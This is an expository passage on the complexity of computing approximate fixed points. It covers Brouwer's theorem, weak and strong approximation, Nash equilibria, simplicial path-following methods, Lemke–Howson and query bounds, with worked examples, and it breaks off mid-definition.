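# The computational complexity of finding approximate fixed points

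## Fixed points, Lipschitz maps and two kinds of approximation

A fixed point of a map F is a point x with F(x) = x. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which dates from 1909, states that every continuous map of the cube [0,1]^d to itself has at least one fixed point. The same holds for the d-dimensional simplex, the set of points with d + 1 non-negative coordinates that sum to 1. This is a segment for d = 1, a triangle for d = 2 and a tetrahedron for d = 3. Kirk (2002), in *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, extends the result to any bounded, closed and convex set K. He encloses K in a large simplex, sends each point of the simplex to the nearest point of K, and then applies F. The combined map has a fixed point, which must lie in K. The first step doesn't move points of K, so this point is also a fixed point of F. The result can fail if K is unbounded or not convex. For example, the map x + 1 has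 no fixed point on the line, and a quarter turn has none on a flat ring.

John Nash used Brouwer's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, and economists use it to prove that a market has prices at which no good's demand exceeds its supply. Both applications need the fixed point itself, but the theorem gives no procedure for finding it. Often a computer could not print it exactly anyway, because in games with three or more players every equilibrium may have irrational coordinates. Algorithms therefore approximate the fixed point, and the complexity question is how much computation this takes as the accuracy, the dimension d and the number of players grow.

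### Norms and the Lipschitz constant

Continuity alone does not limit how much a map can vary between the points where it has been evaluated. Most results on computing fixed points therefore assume a bound on how much the map can stretch distances. A map F has Lipschitz constant L if ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the domain. It is a contraction if L < 1, which means it brings any two distinct points closer together, and non-expansive if L = 1.

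The Lipschitz constant L depends on the norm used to measure distance. The maximum norm ‖v‖∞ of a vector v is its largest coordinate in absolute value. The Euclidean norm ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees preserves Euclidean length, so L = 1 in the Euclidean norm. But the same rotation takes (1, 1) to (0, √2), so L = √2 in the maximum norm.

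Some results on high-dimensional maps use a norm averaged over coordinates, ‖v‖₂/√d. For d = 100, a vector with 0.5 in one coordinate and 0 in the others has maximum norm 0.5, Euclidean norm 0.5 and averaged norm 0.05. A vector with 0.1 in every coordinate has maximum norm 0.1, Euclidean norm 1 and averaged norm 0.1. The averaged norm never exceeds the maximum norm, which never exceeds the Euclidean norm.

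The residual of F at x is the distance between F(x) and x, in the maximum norm unless another is named. A residual of 0.1 therefore means that F shifts no coordinate by more than 0.1. In the averaged norm, a residual of 0.1 is a weaker requirement, because a few coordinates may still shift a long way. Proving that even this is hard to achieve gives a stronger result, which is why Rubinstein (2016) used the averaged norm in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*. His theorem applies even to algorithms that only get F(x) close to x on most coordinates. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) notes how to convert between the averaged and Euclidean norms: dividing both sides of the Lipschitz inequality by √d leaves L unchanged, while an averaged residual of ρ becomes a Euclidean residual of ρ√d. In a million dimensions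 the two residuals differ by a factor of 1,000, so the meaning of "constant accuracy" depends on the norm.

### Weak and strong approximation

A weak ε-approximate fixed point of F is a point whose residual is at most ε, meaning that F moves it by at most ε. A strong ε-approximate fixed point is a point within distance ε of an exact fixed point.

Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, chose the two names because, for the maps that arise in most applications, a method for strong approximation also delivers weak approximation. For a Lipschitz map this takes one line. If z is an exact fixed point, then

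‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(z)‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ (L + 1)‖x − z‖.

So any point within ε/(L + 1) of a fixed point has residual at most ε. The factor L + 1 is necessary. If a map of the interval falls with slope −9 through its fixed point at 0.5, it sends 0.51 to 0.41, and the residual is ten times the distance to the fixed point. *Strong Approximate Consensus Halving and the Borsuk-Ulam Theorem* (2021) has a similar example from fair division, where the task is to cut a resource into two parts that several people all consider equal. A cut can be within ε of a perfect one and still fail the weak criterion for the same ε.

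There is no similar inequality in the other direction, because the graph of F can pass very close to the diagonal far from any fixed point.

Strong approximation also differs from weak approximation in that it depends only on the problem, not on the map chosen to express it, as Yannakakis (2008) observes in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*. For any F on a convex domain, the map G(x) = x + (F(x) − x)/1000 has the same fixed points as F, but its residual at every point is a thousand times smaller. Replacing F with G therefore improves every weak approximation without showing where the fixed points are. A residual is meaningful only when the particular map gives it a meaning, as in games.

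### Exact and approximate equilibria

In a finite game, each of n players has a finite list of actions, and each combination of actions gives every player a payoff. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's actions, and a profile consists of one mixed strategy for each player.

- In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.
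- In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by such a change.
- In an ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability earns within ε of that player's best reply.

Matching pennies shows how these differ. Row and Column each choose heads or tails. Row receives 1 if the coins match, Column receives 1 if they don't, and the loser receives 0.

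| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | Row 1, Column 0 | Row 0, Column 1 |
| Row plays tails | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing heads with probability 0.5. Suppose both choose heads with probability 0.55 instead. Row now earns 0.505 on average and would earn 0.55 by always playing heads, a gain of 0.045. Column earns 0.495 and would earn 0.55 by always playing tails, a gain of 0.055. The profile is therefore a 0.055-Nash equilibrium. It is well-supported only for ε of at least 0.1, because each player gives positive probability to an action that earns 0.1 less than the alternative. The gap between these two values of ε is much wider in other games. For example, a player who puts probability 0.01 on an action that earns 1 less than the alternative loses only 0.01 on average. Every ε-well-supported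 equilibrium is also an ε-Nash equilibrium, and Etessami and Yannakakis cite a proof that computing one kind is polynomially equivalent to computing the other, with a suitable change of ε.

To turn equilibria into fixed points, Nash defined a map on profiles. For one player, let x_j be the current probability of action j, and let g_j be what the player would gain by switching entirely to j. The map replaces x_j by

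(x_j + max{0, g_j}) / (1 + Σ_k max{0, g_k}),

where the sum runs over all of that player's actions. Actions that would do better gain probability, and the denominator makes the total 1 again. The fixed points of this map are exactly the Nash equilibria. In the example it moves Row's probability of heads from 0.55 to 0.595/1.045, about 0.569, and Column's from 0.55 to 0.55/1.055, about 0.521. The residual is about 0.029, while the distance from the true equilibrium is 0.05.

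Etessami and Yannakakis show that, in general, a small residual under Nash's map implies a small incentive to deviate, and vice versa. If no player has more than m actions, every ε-Nash equilibrium has residual at most (m + 1)ε. Conversely, for ε up to 1, any strategy profile with residual below ε²/(4c²m³) is an ε-Nash equilibrium, where c is 1 plus the largest difference between any one player's best and worst payoffs. Weakly approximating a fixed point of Nash's map is therefore the same task as computing an ε-Nash equilibrium, up to a polynomial change in ε.

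Weak approximation is useful in its own right. A player in an ε-Nash equilibrium can gain at most ε by changing strategy, so the equilibrium is stable enough if the time or trouble of changing outweighs that gain. Etessami (2008), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Fixed Points of Algebraic Functions*, writes that the economist Herbert Scarf implicitly argued that weak approximation is enough for many purposes in economics. Someone who wants to know the equilibrium itself, for example to predict how often Row plays heads, needs strong approximation, because an ε-Nash equilibrium may be far from every exact one.

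For some problems, a small residual is useless. In a simple stochastic game, two opponents and chance move a token around a graph, and the first player's winning probabilities from each of d positions satisfy a fixed-point equation. If we start from 0 everywhere and apply the map repeatedly, no coordinate ever falls and their sum never exceeds d, so at most d/ε rounds can raise some coordinate by more than ε. This quickly gives a weak ε-approximate fixed point, but, as Yannakakis stresses, that point does not help estimate the winning probabilities. For example, if the token reaches the winning exit with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise stays put, the guess 0 has a residual of only 0.001, but the true winning probability is 1.

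### Black-box and white-box access

The difficulty of finding either kind of point also depends on what information the algorithm has about F. Under black-box access, it is given d, ε and perhaps L, and can learn about F only through queries, each of which returns F(x) for a point x that it chooses. Complexity is measured by the number of queries and ignores the computation between them, which can be substantial. For example, Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2024), in *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries*, give an algorithm that needs few queries but chooses each one by brute-force search. Some oracles return more than the value of F. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026), the oracle for a smooth map also returns its partial derivatives, and the target is a residual of at most 1/12.

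Restricting algorithms to queries makes it possible to prove lower bounds without an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. A proof can use an adversary who answers each query without having settled on a map in advance. The adversary succeeds if, after T answers, for every point the algorithm might name, some L-Lipschitz map agrees with all the answers and has residual above ε at that point. No deterministic algorithm can then guarantee success with T queries, however much computing power it has. Randomized algorithms need a further argument, usually with a map drawn at random.

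Under white-box access, the algorithm receives the circuit or formula that computes F, and its running time is measured against the length of that description. This is often the realistic case, since a game comes with its payoff table. No finite number of queries is enough for strong approximation of Lipschitz maps in general, but Etessami and Yannakakis note that one can certainly approximate an actual Nash equilibrium in finite time, because Nash's map has an explicit formula. Yannakakis therefore warns that black-box lower bounds do not show that any specific problem, such as finding Nash equilibria, is hard.

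Nobody knows how to prove comparable lower bounds for white-box problems. Running the circuit once is enough to check a proposed weak approximation, so if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find one. Proving that no such algorithm exists would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Researchers instead compare problems by reductions and group them into classes. PPAD consists of the search problems that reduce in polynomial time to finding another end of a path in a huge directed graph. FIXP consists of those that ask for fixed points of maps computed by arithmetic circuits. Sometimes the same construction proves hardness in both the white-box and black-box models. Rubinstein shows that weak approximation in the averaged norm, at a small constant ε, is PPAD-hard when the input is a circuit. He uses the same hard maps to show that finding approximate equilibria of n-player games takes a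 number of payoff queries exponential in n.

### One dimension, and why two are different

For d = 1 the problem is easy even with black-box access. Let F map [0,1] to itself. Then F(x) − x cannot be negative at 0 or positive at 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it is zero somewhere in [0,1]. Bisection searches for such a point by querying the midpoint of the interval. It keeps the right half if F(x) − x is positive there, keeps the left half if it is negative, and stops if it is zero. The remaining interval always contains a fixed point, and each query halves it.

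For F(x) = cos x, with x in radians, the value at 0.5 is 0.878, so a fixed point lies to the right. At 0.75 the value is 0.732, so one lies to the left. At 0.625 and 0.6875 a fixed point again lies to the right, so after four queries the remaining interval is [0.6875, 0.75], which contains the fixed point 0.7391. After k queries every point of the remaining interval is within 2^-k of a fixed point, so twenty queries give an error below one millionth. This is strong approximation, and the number of queries does not depend on L. For a residual of at most ε, about log₂((L + 1)/ε) queries suffice.

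In bisection, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) shows that if the algorithm must send its queries in a fixed number r of batches, the number of queries needed for a weak approximation rises to the order of (1/ε)^(1/r). An algorithm can achieve this bound by using each batch to divide the current interval into that many pieces.

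In two dimensions F(x) − x is a vector, and the signs of its components at the centre of a square do not reveal which half contains a fixed point. On an interval, the signs at the two ends are enough to prove that a fixed point lies between them. The boundary of a square is a curve, so the corresponding test would have to follow how the vector turns along the whole curve. Kirk attributes the difficulty of Brouwer's theorem beyond the line to the lack of a suitable analogue of the intermediate value theorem, and remarks that none of the many known proofs is much simpler for d = 2 than for general d. The difficulty also affects the number of queries needed. Chen and colleagues prove that for non-expansive maps of the square, in the maximum norm, no algorithm with a bounded expected number of queries can always come within 1/4 of a fixed point.

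Weak approximations can still be computed in higher dimensions. Scarf's *The Approximation of Fixed Points of a Continuous Mapping* (1966; journal version 1967) gave a finite method that follows a path of labelled cells to a point with a small residual. *A Refinement Procedure for Computing Fixed Points Using Scarf's Primitive Sets* dates the subject of fixed point computation from this work. Scarf left the worst-case running time open, though he expected the typical running time to be polynomial in the number of variables. *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* later showed that, for every method that relies on evaluating the map, the worst-case number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of digits of accuracy.

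## Following a path of labelled simplices to an approximate fixed point

Harold Kuhn recast Scarf's method in 1968 and 1969, and his version is easier to explain. It divides the simplex into small cells, replaces the map F with a single label at each grid point, and moves from cell to neighbouring cell until it reaches one whose corners together carry every label. If the grid is fine enough, every point of that cell has a small residual.

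### Labels and Sperner's lemma

We number the coordinates of the d-dimensional simplex 0, 1, ..., d. The grid points are the points whose coordinates are all multiples of a grid step δ, where 1/δ is a whole number. Joining neighbouring grid points cuts the simplex into cells, which are small simplices with d + 1 corners each (triangles when d = 2).

The label of a grid point v is the smallest i for which F(v) has a lower i-th coordinate than v. The coordinates of v and of F(v) both sum to 1, so F must lower some coordinate unless v is a fixed point. The search could stop at a fixed point, but to complete the labelling, Etessami and Yannakakis label it with the index of its largest coordinate.

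F cannot lower a coordinate that is already 0, so a grid point with i-th coordinate 0 never has label i. In a triangle, the corner (1,0,0) must therefore have label 0, (0,1,0) label 1 and (0,0,1) label 2. On the side between two corners, only the labels of those two corners occur. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that any labelling with this boundary property has a panchromatic cell, one whose corners have all d + 1 labels.

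For d = 2, we can picture the proof as a walk through a house in which each small triangle is a room and each edge with ends labelled 0 and 1 is a door. A panchromatic room has one door, a room with labels 0, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1 has two, and every other room has none. Doors to the outside can lie only on the side of the large triangle between the corners labelled 0 and 1, because each of the other sides lacks one of these labels. Along that side the labels begin with 0 and end with 1, so they change an odd number of times, and the house has an odd number of outside doors.

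A walk enters through an outside door and leaves each room by its other door, if there is one. It cannot return to a room, because that room would need a third door. There are finitely many rooms, so the walk must end, either in a panchromatic room or outside the house. Each walk that ends outside uses two outside doors, and the number of outside doors is odd, so an odd number of walks, and therefore at least one, end in a panchromatic room. Any other panchromatic rooms come in pairs, as the two ends of walks that stay indoors, so the total number of panchromatic rooms is odd.

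The same argument works in every dimension d, where a door is a face of a cell with its d corners labelled 0 to d − 1. Outside doors lie only on the face of the simplex where the last coordinate is 0, and their number is odd by the lemma for dimension d − 1.

### A worked path

For example, the map F(v0, v1, v2) = (v1, v2, v0) on the triangle moves each coordinate one place round. Its only fixed point is the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A grid step of 1/4 gives 15 grid points and 16 cells. Coordinates below are in quarters, so (3,1,0) stands for (0.75, 0.25, 0).

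F sends (3,1,0) to (1,0,3), which lowers coordinate 0, so the label of (3,1,0) is 0. It sends (2,2,0) to (2,0,2), which leaves coordinate 0 unchanged and lowers coordinate 1, so the label of (2,2,0) is 1. The five grid points on the side with v2 = 0 have labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the only outside door is the edge from (3,1,0) to (2,2,0). The walk from that door passes through three cells.

| Door used to enter | Third corner of the cell | Its image under F | Its label | Next door |
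|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1,0)–(2,2,0) | (2,1,1) | (1,1,2) | 0 | (2,2,0)–(2,1,1) |
| (2,2,0)–(2,1,1) | (1,2,1) | (2,1,1) | 1 | (2,1,1)–(1,2,1) |
| (2,1,1)–(1,2,1) | (1,1,2) | (1,2,1) | 2 | none |

The last cell has corners (2,1,1), (1,2,1) and (1,1,2), with labels 0, 1 and 2. Its centre is the fixed point, but the residual at each corner is 1/4, so the choice of point matters even within this cell.

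### Starting the walk and crossing a door

In a triangle, an outside door is easy to find by checking the labels along one side. In ten dimensions, the outside doors lie on a nine-dimensional face, and finding one is a search of the same kind. Kuhn had two ways around this, and *Simplicial Fixed Point Algorithms* (van der Laan, 1980) describes both in detail.

Kuhn's artificial start adds a layer of cells outside the face with the doors. Each new grid point gets the index of its largest coordinate as its label, regardless of F. With these labels, the enlarged simplex has exactly one outside door, whose position is known in advance. In the example, the new row runs from (5,0,−1) to (0,5,−1), with labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The walk enters between (3,2,−1) and (2,3,−1), passes through the cells completed by (2,2,0) and (3,1,0), and reaches the original triangle through the same door as before.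 Because the enlarged simplex has no other outside door, the walk can end only in a panchromatic cell.

Kuhn's other algorithm needs no extra points and lets the dimension of the search vary. It would begin at the corner (4,0,0), move along the side until it found a label 1 at (2,2,0), then turn into the triangle. If a walk comes back out to the side, the algorithm continues along the side until it finds another door. In higher dimensions it moves between faces of different dimension in the same way.

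Crossing a door takes little work. In Kuhn's subdivision, the corners of each cell have a cyclic order. To leave a cell through the door opposite a corner w, we replace w by the sum of its two neighbours in that order, minus w itself. For example, the second row of the table comes from (2,2,0) + (2,1,1) − (3,1,0) = (1,2,1). One query at the new corner gives its label. If an old corner has the same label, we drop that corner next. A computer therefore needs to store only the current cell and the door just used. Etessami and Yannakakis describe each cell by one corner and a permutation of d numbers, and add a rule that determines the path's direction from the cell alone, as the class PPAD requires.

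*Beyond Sperner's lemma* (Ivanov, 2019) explains that Scarf's original method resembles the proof from Sperner's lemma in outline but does not use triangulations. Scarf started from a finite list of points in the simplex. A set of d + 1 points from the list is primitive if no point on the list exceeds, in every coordinate, the smallest value of that coordinate in the set. If we remove one point from a primitive set, exactly one other point on the list can replace it to give a new primitive set, apart from an exception at the boundary where the search starts. Primitive sets can therefore serve as rooms.

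However, each replacement required searching the whole list, which took a lot of storage. Van der Laan credits Hansen with solving this in 1968 by placing the points in a regular pattern. Each replacement was then the same as a step between neighbouring cells in a triangulation that Freudenthal had described in 1942.

### How fine the grid must be

Any two points of a cell in Kuhn's subdivision differ by at most δ in each coordinate. Suppose that F has Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm and that x is any point of a panchromatic cell. For each i, the cell has a corner v with label i, and F does not raise the i-th coordinate of v. Write F_i for the i-th coordinate of F. Then

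F_i(x) − x_i = [F_i(x) − F_i(v)] + [F_i(v) − v_i] + [v_i − x_i] ≤ Lδ + 0 + δ.

So F raises no coordinate of x by more than (L + 1)δ. The changes in all d + 1 coordinates sum to 0, so a coordinate can fall only by as much as the other d rise in total. This gives

‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ d(L + 1)δ.

A grid step of ε/(d(L + 1)) is therefore enough to make every point of the cell a weak ε-approximate fixed point. Etessami and Yannakakis use a slightly finer grid, which for L ≥ 1 amounts to

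δ = ε / (2L(d + 1)).

The bound is often loose. In the worked example, L = 1, d = 2 and δ = 1/4, so the bound is 1, which is four times the largest residual in the cell.

The factor d comes from the labelling rule. Van der Laan gives another rule, for maps of the whole d-dimensional space that are known to have a fixed point. A grid point gets the label of the coordinate that F raises most, or an extra label if F lowers every coordinate. In a panchromatic cell, the corner with the extra label ensures that F raises no coordinate of x by more than (L + 1)δ, and the corner with label i ensures that F does not lower coordinate i by more than that. The residual is then at most (L + 1)δ in any dimension.

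A grid step of δ gives (1/δ)^d cells. For L = 2 and ε = 0.01, Etessami and Yannakakis's choice of δ is 1/1200 when d = 2, which gives about 1.4 million cells, and 1/4400 when d = 10, which gives about 3 × 10^36. The coarser step ε/(d(L + 1)) reduces these counts to 360,000 and about 6 × 10^34, which does not help much in ten dimensions.

A walk may visit only a tiny fraction of the cells. Van der Laan reports a formula by Michael Todd for the average number of cells that a straight line crosses. If we divide ten-dimensional space into cubes of side 1/4400 and cut each cube into simplices in the standard way, the formula gives an average of about 84,000 cells for a line of length 1. A roughly straight path to the target would therefore be short enough to follow even in ten dimensions, but the door argument does not guarantee that the path is straight. Etessami points out that if a map has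 a short description, is quick to evaluate and does not vary too sharply, each step takes polynomial time, but the number of steps may be exponential.

### Why the cell need not contain a fixed point

In one dimension, a panchromatic cell is an interval on which F(x) − x changes sign, so it always contains a fixed point. This is no longer true in two dimensions. Consider the last cell of the worked example, but with a different map:

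| Corner | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.49, 0.28, 0.23) | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | (0.26, 0.49, 0.25) | 1 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | (0.26, 0.26, 0.48) | 2 |

At the three corners of the cell, twice the change in coordinate 0 plus the change in coordinate 1 equals 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. If the map is linear inside the cell, this sum is at least 0.01 everywhere in it, whereas at a fixed point it would be 0. The cell therefore contains no fixed point, even though it is panchromatic and no point in it moves by more than 0.03. The map can be extended to the whole triangle by sending each point outside the cell to the image of the nearest point of the cell. The extended map has a fixed point just outside the cell, near (0.337, 0.420, 0.243).

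In general the nearest fixed point can be much further away. McKelvey and McLennan (1996), in *Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games*, give a reason that applies to every algorithm that uses only values of F and assumes only that F is continuous. Such an algorithm evaluates F at finitely many points before it stops. We can deform the simplex continuously while keeping those points and their images in place, and carry F along with the deformation. The new map has the same values at those points, so the algorithm returns the same output, but the fixed points can now be almost anywhere else.

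Brouwer's theorem nevertheless follows from Sperner's lemma, by taking a limit. Suppose we take grids with steps 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and choose one point from a panchromatic cell of each. These points may not converge, since successive points can keep landing in distant parts of the simplex, but some subsequence does. The residuals tend to 0, so the continuity of F makes the limit of that subsequence a fixed point.

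Such a subsequence always exists, because we can cut the simplex into two pieces, keep a piece that contains infinitely many of the chosen points, and repeat with that piece. But we can't tell from any finite number of computed points which piece contains infinitely many. Etessami and Yannakakis note that Scarf pointed out that this part of the argument is nonconstructive. His algorithm makes the combinatorial part of Brouwer's proof constructive, which is enough for weak approximation.

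### Reusing a coarse answer

The algorithms of Scarf and Kuhn work on a fixed grid and start at or beyond the boundary of the simplex. Someone who wants a more accurate answer has to choose a finer grid and start again, so the work on the coarse grid is wasted. By the early 1970s Orin Merrill and B. Curtis Eaves had each found a way to avoid this, though their methods require one extra dimension.

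Merrill's restart method, which van der Laan calls the sandwich method, places two copies of the simplex one above the other and fills the space between them with cells. These cells have d + 2 corners, and a door is now a face that carries all d + 1 labels. The upper copy takes its labels from F. The lower copy has artificial labels, chosen so that its only panchromatic cell lies at a starting point the user chooses. The walk enters through that cell. It cannot leave through the sides, where a label is always missing, or through the bottom, which has no other door, so it must end at a panchromatic cell of the upper copy. The user then makes the grid finer and starts the next run from the point just found. If a fixed point of F is close by, the new walk may be short.

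Eaves's method refines the grid during a single walk. It stacks layers, each with a finer grid than the one below, and the walk climbs through them. Whenever the walk reaches a new layer, it has found a panchromatic cell at that grid step, and the user can stop there or let it continue. The walk may return to coarser layers before it climbs further. In the original version, the grid step could shrink by a factor of at most two from one layer to the next, but van der Laan constructs a version that allows any factor. *A Refinement Procedure for Computing Fixed Points Using Scarf's Primitive Sets* applies refinement to Scarf's original setting, with each coarse solution as the start of the next finer problem.

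These methods can be very fast near a solution. McKelvey and McLennan cite a 1977 result by Romesh Saigal that, for suitably smooth maps, simplicial methods can converge quadratically if the grid step shrinks at the right rate, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each refinement. Smooth homotopy methods, which use derivatives to follow a curve, exploit the same smoothness more directly. But fast convergence near a solution does not limit the length of the path leading there. McKelvey and McLennan also cite Todd's 1982 proof that piecewise-linear path-following can take exponentially many steps even on affine linear problems.

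Restarts work less smoothly for games, because the domain of Nash's map is a product of simplices, one for each player. A common version of the search stops when it has found the labels of all of one player's actions. On a finer grid, it may have to find all of a different player's labels instead, and McKelvey and McLennan warn that the search may then go out to the boundary before returning to roughly where it began.

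Restarting can also help find more than one solution. In *Constructing Pure-Exchange Economies with Many Equilibria*, Gauthier, Kehoe and Quintin developed a restart algorithm based on Scarf's and used it to compute all 15 equilibria of an economy with four consumers and four goods.

### The Lemke–Howson path for two-player games

In 1964, Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson published an algorithm for two-player games that follows a path along the edges of a polyhedron to an exact Nash equilibrium. Scarf built on their argument.

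We give every action of both players a weight of at least 0. The score of an action is what it would earn against the opponent's weights, and no score may exceed 1. The weights that satisfy these conditions form a polyhedron. We call an action settled if its weight is 0 or its score is 1. If every action is settled and the weights are not all 0, we get a Nash equilibrium by dividing each player's weights by their sum, because every action with positive weight has a score of 1, the highest allowed.

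The algorithm starts at the corner where all weights are 0. Every action is settled there, but the weights don't define any strategies. The algorithm picks one action and raises its weight until some other action reaches a score of 1. That other action is now settled in two ways, by its score of 1 and its weight of 0, so the algorithm can raise its weight next. If a weight falls to 0 instead, the algorithm lets that action's score drop below 1. It stops when the action it first picked is settled again.

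In matching pennies, where Row wants the coins to match, the path that starts with Row's heads has four steps:

| Weight that rises from 0 to 1 | Action whose score reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| Row's heads | Column's tails |
| Column's tails | Row's tails |
| Row's tails | Column's heads |
| Column's heads | Row's heads |

Row's heads is now settled and the path ends. All four weights are 1, so each player chooses heads with probability 0.5, which is the equilibrium.

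This always works for the same reason as the rooms and doors. At every corner in the middle of the path, exactly one action is settled in two ways, which gives the path one edge to arrive by and one to leave by. The starting corner and the equilibria have only one such edge each. If there are no ties, the path from the start must therefore end at an equilibrium, and the total number of equilibria is odd. Eaves later added a rule for breaking ties. If the payoffs are rational numbers, so are all the numbers in the calculation, and the answer is exact. The argument uses neither Brouwer's theorem nor a convergent subsequence.

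McKelvey and McLennan describe an example by Robert Wilson of a game with equilibria that Lemke–Howson cannot reach, even if it restarts from each equilibrium it finds and tries every choice of first action. They add that one cannot tell during the calculation how close the path is to its end. Katta Murty showed in 1978 that Lemke's extension of the method to linear complementarity problems, a wider class that includes two-player games, can take exponentially many steps.

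With three or more players, an action's score depends on products of the other players' weights, so the straight edges become curves. Wilson and Joachim Rosenmüller independently extended the algorithm to this case in 1971, but in 1996 McKelvey and McLennan knew of no computer implementation. They considered it more practical to apply a Scarf-type search to Nash's map, which gives an ε-Nash equilibrium instead of an exact one.

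## How many queries are needed when the dimension is fixed

The walk through labelled simplices always finds a weak approximation, but it may visit a large share of the cells. We could also query every point of a fine grid. Let M be the Lipschitz constant of the displacement F(x) − x. Some grid point lies within half a grid step of a fixed point, and its residual is at most M times that distance. A grid step of 2ε/M therefore guarantees a point with residual at most ε, and such a grid has about (M/2ε)^d points. The question is how far below this number of queries an algorithm with black-box access can get when d is fixed and ε shrinks.

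M differs from L by at most 1, so when L ≥ 2, M/ε and L/ε are within a factor of two of each other. M is slightly more natural here because scaling down every displacement shrinks M and the residuals by the same factor.

### The bounds of 1989 and 2008

Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis gave the first answer in *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points*, whose journal version appeared in 1989. For d = 2 they proved upper and lower bounds of the same order, M/ε. For d of 3 or more, their upper bound was of order (M/ε)^d, which is no better than querying the whole grid. Their lower bound, as Diakonikolas (2025), in *Pushing the Complexity Boundaries of Fixed-Point Equations*, restates it, was

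(c(1/ε − 10)M)^(d−2)

for ε below 1/10, where c is a constant of at least 10^-5. They conjectured that c could be close to 1. If we ignore constants, a problem with d = 3 and M/ε = 1000 could therefore need anything from a thousand queries to a billion.

*Matching Algorithmic Bounds for Finding a Brouwer Fixed Point* (Chen and Deng, 2008) closed the gap by improving both bounds. The number of queries needed is of order (L/ε)^(d−1) for every constant d of at least 2. The November 2026 version of *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* still gives this as the best known upper bound.

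| Dimension d | Whole grid, L/ε = 1000 | (L/ε)^(d−1), L/ε = 1000 | (L/ε)^(d−1) with one more digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^6 | 10^3 | 10^4 |
| 3 | 10^9 | 10^6 | 10^8 |
| 5 | 10^15 | 10^12 | 10^16 |

The table leaves out constant factors. At a million queries per second, 10^12 queries take about twelve days, and 10^16 take more than 300 years. Each additional decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the number of queries by 10^(d−1), whereas bisection on an interval needs three or four more queries per digit.

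These bounds concern maps that may stretch distances. Contractions need far fewer queries. *Query-Efficient Fixpoints of ℓp-Contractions* (2025) gives an algorithm that needs on the order of d²(log(1/ε) + log(1/(1 − L))) queries.

### From a map to a grid of arrows

Chen and Deng's algorithm works on a grid with M/ε steps along each side of the cube. It queries F at grid points and stops if it finds a zero, which is a point where the residual is at most ε. Only the other points get arrows. If x is one of them, F changes at least one of its coordinates by more than ε. The algorithm takes the last such coordinate, i, and gives x an arrow along axis i, in the direction F moves that coordinate.

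Two neighbouring grid points, including diagonal neighbours, differ by at most ε/M in each coordinate, so their displacements differ by at most ε. If F raises a coordinate by more than ε at one of them, it cannot lower the same coordinate by more than ε at the other. Neighbours therefore never have opposite arrows, and a grid map with this property is direction-preserving. Since F maps the cube to itself, no arrow points out of the grid.

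Takuya Iimura proved in 2003 that every direction-preserving map of this kind has a zero. His proof extended the grid map to a continuous one and applied Brouwer's theorem, so it did not lead to an algorithm. Chen and Deng found a direct proof by counting, and the count also shows where to look for a zero.

### Halving the grid

To extend bisection to two dimensions, Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis used the winding number, which is the net number of full turns that F(x) − x makes as x goes once round the boundary of a region. If it is not 0, the region contains a fixed point. If we cut such a region in two, the winding numbers of the halves add up to that of the whole, so at least one half also has a nonzero winding number. The winding number is hard to generalize to higher dimensions in a form that suits this kind of search. Chen and Deng replaced it with a count and used only its parity.

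For d = 2, call an edge between adjacent grid points bad if one end has an arrow to the right and the other an arrow up. Suppose no corner of a unit square is a zero. If the square has a bad edge, none of its corners has an arrow to the left or down, because all four corners are neighbours. Every arrow therefore points right or up. As we go once round the square, the arrows switch between these two directions an even number of times, so the number of bad edges is even.

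If a rectangle has no zeros, the sum of these numbers over its unit squares is even. The sum counts each bad edge inside the rectangle twice and each bad edge on the boundary once, so the boundary has an even number of bad edges. A rectangle with an odd number of bad edges on its boundary therefore contains a zero.

To start with an odd number, the algorithm surrounds the grid with an extra layer of points whose arrows point inwards. In the example below, the original grid is the nine points with x and y from 1 to 3.

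| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 4 | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ |
| y = 3 | → | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ← |
| y = 2 | → | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ← |
| y = 1 | → | → | → | zero | ← |
| y = 0 | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ |

The only bad edge on the outer boundary is the one from (0,0) to (0,1). The algorithm first queries the middle slice, x = 2, and finds one bad edge there, from (2,0) to (2,1). The left half has two bad edges on its boundary and the right half has one, so the algorithm keeps the right half. Next it queries the rest of the slice y = 2 and finds no bad edge. The lower part still has one bad edge on its boundary and the upper part has none, so the algorithm keeps the lower part. The third slice, x = 3, contains the zero at (3,1), so the search ends after five queries on a grid of nine points.

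A cut always leaves exactly one half with an odd number of bad edges on its boundary. The counts for the two halves add up to an odd number because each bad edge on the old boundary is counted once and each bad edge on the slice is counted twice.

In d dimensions, the boundary consists of (d − 1)-dimensional unit cubes instead of edges, and the definition of "bad" builds up one dimension at a time. A single point is bad if its arrow points in the positive direction of axis 1. A t-dimensional unit cube is bad if two conditions hold:

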